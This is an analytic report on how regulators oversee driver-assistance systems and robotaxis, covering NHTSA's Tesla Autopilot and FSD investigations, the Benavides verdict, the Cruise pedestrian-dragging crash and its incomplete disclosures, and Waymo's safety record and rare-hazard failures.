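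NHTSA's crash review cannot show whether drivers using Autopilot crashed more often than other drivers. Tesla's cars mostly send automatic reports only of crashes in which an airbag or similar device fires, and airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that US police record. Even a severe crash may go unreported if it breaks the antenna or happens where there is no signal. NHTSA therefore based its case on how avoidable the crashes were. That is reasonable grounds for finding a defect, but it does not show whether Autopilot prevented other crashes.

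In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every US model with Autopilot (recall 23V-838). Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but accepted in its recall filing that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that made the visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, added more checks on drivers' attention and allowed the car to suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly stopped paying attention.

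When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a recall query, RQ24009, to find out whether the update had worked. Cars with the new software had crashed, and the agency's own tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Digital Trends listed no outcome for the query in a timeline it compiled two and a half years later. An over-the-air recall can reach nearly every car within weeks, but delivering the update doesn't show that it worked.

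Emergency scenes remain a problem. Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed his account when Digital Trends described the crash, but the car's data may show whether FSD was on.

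### Glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's current engineering analysis, EA26002, concerns how FSD performs when its cameras have poor visibility. The agency opened it on 18 March 2026, and it covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It grew out of a preliminary evaluation that began in October 2024 with four crashes.

Tesla's cars once used both radar and cameras, but in mid-2021 the company began to rely on cameras alone. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (signal-to-noise ratio). He also argued that people drive with only their eyes. The argument about noise has some merit when radar and cameras disagree, because the software must then choose between them. It is much weaker in thick fog, where radar may still work when cameras do not.

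Tesla added degradation detection software to cover this weakness. It is supposed to detect when glare, fog, smoke or airborne dust has made the camera images unreliable, and to warn the driver early enough to take over. Ordinary rain and darkness are less of a problem because the car has wipers and headlights.

NHTSA's questions to Tesla suggest that the software estimates from camera images how likely it is that visibility has deteriorated, and acts when the estimate crosses a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the car will warn its driver and slow down unnecessarily, but if it is too high, the car will carry on in very poor visibility. Uber's engineers faced a similar choice when they suppressed emergency braking to avoid false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla about every change it has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the unnecessary braking they cause.

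NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the analysis, reports nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. The software failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, gave no warning until immediately before the crash, or both. NHTSA then found more crashes in similar conditions in material Tesla had sent. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

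Poor camera images can cause the system to miss both an obstacle and the need to warn the driver. An attentive driver would notice thick fog without a warning, but can't tell by looking through the windscreen how much glare has affected a camera mounted elsewhere.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, when a Tesla hit a pedestrian. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and the next day began developing an update to the degradation detection software. NHTSA does not say when Tesla learned of the crash, but Jalopnik notes that the agency is separately investigating the company over late crash reports.

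Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weak claim, because affecting a crash could mean no more than warning the driver slightly earlier. It also implies that the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

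There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents. Federal investigators learn of most crashes from the manufacturer, so their count will also be incomplete if the company cannot reliably search its own records.

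On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" technique that it said eliminated the loss of performance in glare. NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation (2026) records the claim, but the agency did not know which cars had the update.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests, many with a dozen parts. For each of the letter's 15 examples of Tesla's marketing, the agency asks whether the statement matches what the system was designed to do, whether it matches what the system has done in testing or on the road, whether it implies more capability than the system has, and whether Tesla plans to correct it. The first two questions separate intended competence from demonstrated competence, which Tesla tends to conflate in its advertising.

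Several of NHTSA's other requests concern the driver. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen could miss a silent yellow message, though Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. NHTSA asks for the studies behind the decision. It also asks Tesla to list where drivers may put their hands and what else they may do while using FSD, and to show how this affects their reaction times.

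The agency also asked about "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA said the document seemed particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and requested related emails, meeting notes and test records. The title is suggestive, but without the contents it proves little about what Tesla knew.

Perhaps the most useful request is for mileage. NHTSA asked Tesla for the total miles driven each month since July 2024, broken down by model and by whether the driver was using FSD, Autopilot, cruise control or none of them. The Standing General Order does not require these figures. The agency could use them to calculate crash rates itself, although Tesla may ask it to keep the mileage figures confidential.

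Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The agency has announced no recall from the investigation. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) identified three more deadly US crashes in which Tesla had reported one of its systems as engaged. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about these crashes.

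### Red lights and railway crossings

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into FSD breaking traffic laws, covering 2.88 million vehicles. The Chinese news agency Xinhua wrote in *US to investigate nearly 2.9 million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas* that NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. Other reports described cars changing lanes into oncoming traffic. NHTSA also planned to examine how FSD behaves at railway crossings. Some owners complained that Tesla had neither fixed the problem with traffic lights nor acknowledged it.

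Fifty-eight reports from 2.88 million vehicles is a small number, and it can't show how often the failures occur, because many drivers who stop the car in time will never report the incident. But red lights are a routine part of driving, so running one is hard to dismiss as an edge case. Supervising the car is also difficult. A driver whose car has stopped at the last thousand red lights is unlikely to expect it to run the next one, and by the time it is clear that the car isn't slowing, there may be little room left to brake.

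### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he suffered severe injuries.

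Tesla had previously defended such cases by blaming the driver. It won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The Key Largo case was different because the people suing had not been in the car. They had never agreed to watch the road, so Tesla could not blame them for failing to do so.

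In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and the driver, McGee, responsible for the rest, as The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $42 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company alone.

Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the car had no defect, that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, and that Tesla had given extensive warnings. It also objected to the jury hearing Musk's statements about Autopilot and evidence about accidents that Tesla considered too different from this one. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds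 $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

Tesla also disputes the amount. It argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation awarded against it, which would cut the total to about $169 million, and that the US Constitution limits them to an amount equal to that compensation, which would cut the total to about $85 million. *Model S on Autopilot kills bystander* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji, reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the limit of three times in a July 2026 brief to the appeal court, though they would prefer the court to throw out the verdict. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that the verdict could stifle innovation, as Kang reported in *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (2026).

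The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, according to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026). In November, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla's latest filing again blames McGee's recklessness.

The jury's division of fault seems more sensible than the outcome in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the person at the wheel. McGee took his eyes off the road at 62 mph, which no warning or product name excuses, and the jury gave him most of the blame. But Tesla decided how the car would check his attention and where Autopilot would operate, and it could foresee that some drivers would look away. The size of the punitive award is easier to dispute than the finding that Tesla was partly at fault.

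### California's case against the product names

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, sought to act against Tesla's licences over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge found that Tesla had misled drivers and recommended a 30-day suspension. The department adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 and said in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) that Tesla's use of both names was misleading.

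The department softened the penalty, however. According to Electrek (2026), it permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to stop using the word "Autopilot". On 17 February, the department announced that Tesla had complied in its California marketing and would keep its licences (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

Tesla had gone further than the department required. In January, it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada. Electrek points out that this also steered owners towards FSD, which Tesla was then moving to subscription only. California therefore got rid of the more modest name, while Tesla could keep "Full Self-Driving" because it had added that a driver must supervise. In Europe, Tesla offered to use "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany's transport ministry called the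 name misleading, and it could presumably do the same in the US.

Buyers are also suing over what Tesla told them the cars could do. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports that in August 2026 the company asked an appeal court to break up their class action, arguing that there was no proof every buyer had seen the statement in question. This is a fair objection to compensating all of them for the same statement, but a regulator can act against misleading advertising without showing how it affected each customer.

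### Tesla's defence and its crash figures

Part of Tesla's defence is that the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Crash reports can make the software look worse than it was. In Texas, a Model 3 ran into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

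Tesla says that FSD is nine times safer than a human driver. Its October 2026 safety report records 1,579 "major collisions", those that set off an airbag or another restraint, in 9.48 billion miles of driving with FSD over twelve months in North America. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives the figures.

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
| --- | --- |
| Tesla with FSD | 6,006,200 |
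| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,164 |

The claim of nine times compares the first row with the last. But Teslas that people drive themselves go about three times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle, and none of that difference is an effect of FSD. Automatic emergency braking may account for some of it, as may the cars' age, their owners and the roads they use. Comparing the first two rows is fairer, and there FSD's advantage is about three times. That would still be impressive if the two kinds of driving were otherwise alike.

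Miles driven with FSD and miles driven manually may well not be comparable, because drivers choose when to use FSD. City streets have more junctions and pedestrians than highways, and crashes are more frequent there. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter hostile to Tesla, calculates from the company's reports that 42% of FSD miles were off the highway, up from 36% a year earlier. If crashes were three times as frequent per mile off the highway, and 70% of manual miles were driven there, manual driving would produce about 30% more crashes per mile even if FSD made no difference. The crash ratio and the 70% share are invented, and the real effect could be larger or smaller. Weather and time of day could distort the comparison in the same way.

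Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it. Such a crash counts against FSD even when the driver had already taken over, and no matter who was at fault. But if the driver took over from FSD six seconds before, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. NHTSA uses a window of 15 seconds in its current investigation and 30 seconds for its crash reports. Tesla could easily publish its results for all three windows.

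Tesla's cars drive enough miles on FSD to assess its safety. They cover the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's RAND report in less than two weeks. At the death rate the report used as its benchmark, 9.48 billion miles would produce about 103 deaths. But Tesla's headline figures count airbag deployments, not deaths, and nobody outside the company has audited them. The claim that version 15 is 25 times better is even weaker, because Tesla has not defined the "critical interventions" it counts or said what it is comparing them with.

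Even a perfect comparison would measure FSD with a person supervising it. If the software is about to run a red light and the driver brakes in time, Tesla's figures count it as driving without a collision. The figures may be good evidence that FSD and an attentive driver are safer together than the driver alone. They can't show how safe the car would be with nobody watching, which matters because Tesla also runs a driverless taxi service. To estimate how safe FSD is unsupervised, an outsider would need to know how often drivers intervene and what would have happened if they hadn't.

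## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran taxis in San Francisco with no safety driver or customer at the wheel to catch the software's mistakes. Permits from the state of California gave the company authority to operate them. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a woman, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the permits 22 days later, partly because of what the car had done and partly because Cruise had left out information when it described the crash.

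### Two agencies, several permits

Two state agencies regulate robotaxi companies in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, for testing without one, and for deployment, meaning ordinary use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry paying passengers. The city of San Francisco has no power to grant or refuse a permit.

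The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) widened Cruise's authority in stages. *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) let Cruise carry passengers without a safety driver on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August 2023, *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) approved Cruise's request to expand its operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars could operate. A CPUC press release (2023) announced further authority the same day for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. Six days later, San Francisco (2023) asked the commission to suspend Cruise's approval, complaining that it set no limits on area, hours or fleet size.

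*California Approves Autonomous Cars Over Local Concerns* (Ionescu, 2023) reports that the commissioners voted 3–1 after six and a half hours of public comment. They had evidence that driverless cars had hindered first responders more than 50 times, for instance by driving over fire hoses. In a statement quoted by Automotive Dive, the Teamsters union said the commission had bypassed the recommendations of the city's fire chief and its Police Officers Association. Although the union had an interest in protecting drivers' jobs, the fire chief was concerned about her crews' work.

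According to the CPUC's resolution, Cruise had met the requirements set in the commission's earlier decisions. The city objected that those requirements were too weak. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the CPUC to make the cars meet safety requirements before allowing their operations to expand.

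Cruise said its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That is less than a fiftieth of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to assess the risk of deaths. A record with no injured pedestrians also can't show what the cars do after hitting one.

### The collision

Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car did. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and much of the technical detail in the public version of its report is blacked out.

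At about 9.29 p.m., a Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light to cross Market Street. When the light changed, both crossed the junction. A woman was walking across the far side against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the next lane. Its driver then fled.

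The Cruise car had correctly identified and tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning software checked only whether either of them would cross the car's own path, not whether the Nissan might hit her and knock her sideways. The car began to brake a quarter of a second before it reached her, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

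Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and she landed in the lane only 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent also calculated that the car would have avoided her if the software had commanded it to brake when she landed. The Nissan had hit her about two seconds earlier, so a system that reacted to that first collision might have stopped in time, although Exponent was doubtful.

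The software was more clearly at fault for what happened next. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, by which time its left front wheel had run over her. Less than a tenth of a second later, it pulled forward at up to 7.7 mph with her underneath.

The software chose its response to a crash based partly on where the car had been hit, which it worked out from the last tracked position of whatever the car had hit. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this detected only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but the software ranked a side impact as less severe, so the car tried to pull over to the edge of the road.

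The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not register that the car was there. If either the map or the estimate of the impact had been right, the car would presumably have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor crash, because a car that stays in a live lane can cause a second crash or block an ambulance. California also requires driverless cars to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" on their own. But moving is only safer if the car is clear of the person it has hit. Cruise's software chose a destination for the car without a reliable estimate of where the woman was. It did not infer that someone who had just been in front of the car, and had not reappeared, was probably under it.

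This failure differed from the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg. Cruise's collision software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, so it could have responded safely without recognising the woman, as long as it located her correctly. A side camera showed her lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and then did not track them. Exponent observed that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what.

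The car eventually stopped because one of its wheels was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, reportedly said the next day that this was fortunate, since the car could otherwise have driven up to 100 feet looking for a place to pull over. Cruise later told the DMV that its remote assistance staff in Arizona gave the car instructions only after its final stop, and the first stop was far too short for anyone to intervene.

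Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked on 3 October whether the company should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the evidence did not justify doing so, given the cars' overall record. Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The full sequence was unusual, but a person ending up in front of or beneath a car is a foreseeable result of hitting a pedestrian.

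### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise's staff quickly worked out what had happened. At 3.45 a.m., Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people. At 6.28, staff received a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the dragging, and senior leaders discussed the dragging again at 6.45. The company then briefed officials.

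| Audience | First briefing | What Cruise showed or said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mayor's office | 3 October, morning | Played the full video over a poor connection, without mentioning the dragging |
| NHTSA | 3 October, 10.30 a.m. | Tried to play the full video, which cut out, and did not mention the dragging; sent the video at 1.40 p.m. |
| DMV and highway patrol | 3 October, 11.30 a.m. | Did not mention the dragging; disputes with the DMV which footage it played; uploaded the full video on 13 October |
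| CPUC | 3 October, about 12.30 p.m., by phone | Did not mention the dragging; sent the full video on 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | 3 October, 3.30 p.m. | Played the full video without trouble and confirmed the dragging when asked |

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) cites two people familiar with the footage who said the dragging was easy to miss. Yet two Cruise employees who first saw it at the afternoon meeting with city officials noticed at once that the car moved again, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". The video was probably adequate for people watching closely on a good connection, but it was a poor way to inform the DMV. According to Cruise employees, some DMV staff did not watch all of it because they were shocked at seeing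 the woman injured.

Cruise's briefing of NHTSA is the best documented. Notes from a preparatory meeting, attributed to a deputy general counsel, described the car's movement as the "Biggest issue candidly". The same team had a prepared statement that Cruise had not identified a fault in the car's response. During the briefing, Wood either said or agreed that the last thing anyone would want was to move the car with a pedestrian underneath. He was probably talking about the rescue, but nobody explained that the car had already moved while the pedestrian was under it. A company lawyer wrote to a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

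Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also failed to disclose the dragging, although the agency's Standing General Order required an account of the "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left the drafting largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. The first report was submitted on 3 October, and the second, a week later, said there was nothing to add. Cruise included the dragging in a report only on 3 November, at GM's urging and ten days after the DMV had suspended its permits.

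All but one of the Cruise employees at the DMV meeting said that Wood had played the full video, with interruptions. The DMV maintains that the footage ended when the car first stopped. A forensic check of Wood's computer could not determine which account was correct. On 10 October, the DMV asked for video from all nine cameras. Three days later, Cruise instead showed it a longer version with six views, which left out the low front cameras that showed the impact most clearly. Officials asked for the original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

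The CPUC and Cruise also disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video during the phone call. A Cruise employee says that he offered, and some internal messages support his account, but the CPUC analyst swore that he did not. In its written answers on 19 October, Cruise said that the car had pulled out of the lane but did not say that it had dragged anyone.

Cruise gave journalists a false account of the crash. Early reports had blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash and left out the Nissan, and Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting them. They showed reporters a clip that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, and said the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This statement was an honest mistake when the communications team drafted it just after midnight, but Cruise was still repeating it that afternoon, hours after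 its leaders had learned it was false.

### Incompetence or intent

Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence it reviewed did not establish that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Nobody was in charge of the briefings, and different people attended each one. The chief legal officer said he did not know about the dragging when he went into the DMV meeting. Cruise disbanded its crisis team within a day of the crash.

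Quinn Emanuel's best argument is that Cruise would hardly have sent the video to NHTSA on the first afternoon, and shown it to three city agencies, if it was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. This makes a coordinated cover-up unlikely, but employees could still have realised that officials had missed the worst part and chosen not to tell them. The firm heard second-hand that one person left the DMV meeting saying that they had "dodged a bullet". It also acknowledged that two senior employees may have been relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, but thought this fell short of an intent to deceive.

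The firm, working for Cruise and GM, interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, but it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not describe GM's. Readers therefore can't tell what GM knew during October or when it began pressing for fuller disclosure.

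Luu, an engineer who published a condensed version of the report, thinks the conduct it condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If so, the problem goes beyond a few bad managers. A software company can usually wait to be asked about a fault, but a driverless car company's regulator needs that information immediately and may have no other way of getting it.

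### Penalties for misleading a regulator

The consequences came from several agencies over the next 14 months:

- On 24 October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date. Cruise could still test with safety drivers.
- By 27 October, Cruise had stopped driverless operations in every city, as Hull and Welch (2023), in *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*, reported.
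- On 2 November, Cruise filed a recall of 950 driving systems. It said that new software would have kept the car still after the collision.
- In June 2024, the CPUC approved a penalty of $112,500. Cruise had initially offered $75,000.
- On 30 September 2024, Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA, a binding settlement that included a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete crash reports and at least two years of closer oversight.
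- On 14 November 2024, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms.
- On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

Vogt resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise also laid off 24% of its employees in December 2023.

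The criminal admission seems to conflict with Quinn Emanuel's finding on intent. The two can be partly reconciled, because the firm had called its finding provisional and the admission concerned a written report rather than the video briefings. Companies also accept wording in settlements that they might contest at trial. Even so, after November 2024 it is hard to attribute the episode only to a bad internet connection and poor judgement. Federal prosecutors held the company itself to account, whereas in Tempe only the safety driver had faced charges.

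The three financial penalties add up to about $2.1 million, which is little deterrent to a company of GM's size. Losing the permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run its main service. How much this contributed to GM's withdrawal is uncertain. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and it might have reached the same decision without the crash.

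### Whether the permit system worked

The DMV acted quickly by the standards of vehicle regulation. NHTSA took more than two years from opening its Autopilot investigation to secure a recall. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits once it found an unreasonable risk to the public, without having to prove a defect across a whole fleet. Cruise then had to satisfy the department before its cars could drive without a safety driver again. This is a considerable advantage over a system in which the cars keep running while the regulator gathers evidence.

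But the DMV was slow to learn that the car had moved again and dragged the woman, which was the most important fact about the crash. Its suspension order says it found out only by talking to another government agency. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on the road with the same software for three weeks. If Cruise had explained the dragging on 3 October, the DMV could have considered immediately whether to stop the cars.

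Because California divided oversight among agencies, Cruise could give them inconsistent briefings, but one agency could also learn from another what Cruise had failed to tell it. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits. The CPUC, which had voted in August to expand the service, did not order Cruise to explain itself until 1 December.

The reporting rules were also flawed. As Cruise read them, a company had to tell the DMV less about a crash once its cars had moved from testing to public service, when they had more authority and were likely to be driving more miles. The DMV has a collision form that requires a description of what happened, but Cruise understood it to apply only to cars on a testing permit. The car in this crash had a deployment permit, so Cruise sent the DMV a form that covered only insurance.

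It is also unclear whether the crash alone would have led the California DMV to suspend Cruise's permits. The DMV suspended driverless testing both because the car's behaviour showed a danger and because Cruise failed to disclose the pullover. Its order on the deployment permit, citing a separate rule, also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. A more candid company might have kept its permits while it fixed the software, which could have been a reasonable outcome if the DMV had first restricted the cars.

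The people who objected in August did not anticipate this failure. The fire chief was worried about cars getting in the way at emergencies. A longer trial on fewer streets might not have produced a case of a person trapped under a car, but a test with a dummy on the ground could have simulated one. After the suspension, the DMV asked Cruise to explain the cause, show how it had tested any changes, and provide its analysis of hazards to pedestrians. The DMV could have made that hazard analysis a condition of the deployment permit from the start.

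A simpler remedy for the disclosure problem is to require companies to send regulators the complete recording of any injury crash within hours. Cruise's full video was available at 2.14 a.m., before any of the briefings. California has since gained powers to impose partial restrictions and issue notices of noncompliance, and Britain has legislated to make withholding safety information an offence. Penalties give companies a reason to be candid, but with an automatic transfer of the video, the DMV would have learned about the dragging even if no one at Cruise had mentioned it.

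## Waymo at school buses and motorway work zones, 2025 to 2026

Waymo outlasted Cruise and became the leading robotaxi company in the United States, providing more than half a million trips a week by November 2026. The best studies suggest that its cars crash far less often than human drivers. But they also drove past stopped school buses and into closed motorway lanes, and continued to do both after Waymo updated the software to prevent it. A fleet can be safer than human drivers overall and still be unfit for particular tasks, so its fitness for those tasks needs separate evidence.

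### The evidence that Waymo's cars are safer

The strongest study comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers driving without a safety driver up to the end of January 2025. It uses crashes reported under NHTSA's Standing General Order and compares Waymo's crash rates with human rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places.

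Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury than the human benchmark. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Those causing a reported injury were 96% less frequent (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those setting off an airbag were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 crash types they compared.

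Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Liability claims are a useful check because, unlike crash counts, they roughly reflect who was at fault.

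Waymo has since claimed a 95% reduction in serious crashes and an 82% reduction in crashes causing injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Outsiders can check only part of this claim, because the crash reports are public but the mileage figures come from Waymo. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as its fleet grew, but that the crash rate per million miles fell, according to the newspaper's analysis of federal data. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, accepts that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers but says they often "can't understand context" (WPXI, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*).

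Raw crash counts are much less informative, because Waymo would be expected to have most of the crashes. A California State Assembly paper describes it as the only company with a deployment permit, and puts its driving at 61.5 million miles since 2023. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving automated vehicles that California had recorded for the year by 19 November.

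There is less evidence on deaths. Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week that autumn, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that pace they would have reached about 240 million by the end of November 2026, compared with the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The actual total is probably higher because the fleet has more than doubled, but the software has changed many times over those miles.

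For school buses and motorways, the main weakness of the peer-reviewed study is that its data end in January 2025. Waymo released the software that made its cars pass school buses in August 2025, and it opened motorway rides to the public that November.

### How an average can hide a dangerous failure

The figures in the following example are invented, except the 80% reduction in injury crashes, which matches the fivefold reduction Waymo claimed in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

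Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 80 injury crashes, where human drivers would have 400 over the same distance. The fleet also meets a rare hazard, such as a closed motorway lane, once every 100,000 miles. It mishandles one in ten of these encounters, whereas human drivers mishandle one in 200. One failure in 50 injures somebody.

| Over 100 million miles | Human drivers | Fleet |
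| --- | --- | --- |
| Injury crashes in ordinary driving | 400 | 80 |
| Encounters with the hazard | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures at the hazard | 5 | 100 |
| Injury crashes from those failures | 0.1 | 2 |
| All injury crashes | 400.1 | 82 |

The fleet is twenty times as likely as a human driver to fail at the hazard, but its overall reduction in injury crashes falls only from 80% to 79.5%. No real study could detect that difference. If the fleet failed at the hazard every time, it would have 100 injury crashes, and its operator could still advertise a 75% reduction.

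The hazard barely affects the average because its contribution to the crash rate is the product of three small numbers:

encounters per mile × chance of failure × chance that a failure injures someone

In the example, that is 0.00001 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.02 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.8 from ordinary driving. Counting failures per mile instead of injuries per mile helps only a little, since one failure per million miles sounds rare. The problem is obvious when the 100 failures are divided by the 1,000 encounters, which gives a failure rate of 10%.

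Counting encounters also makes competence easier to demonstrate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a company that wants 95% confidence that its cars fail in less than 1% of encounters needs about 300 encounters in a row without a failure. The fleet in the example would have to drive 30 million miles to meet the hazard 300 times. Staff with cones and a test track could stage 300 lane closures in a few weeks, although real closures would vary more.

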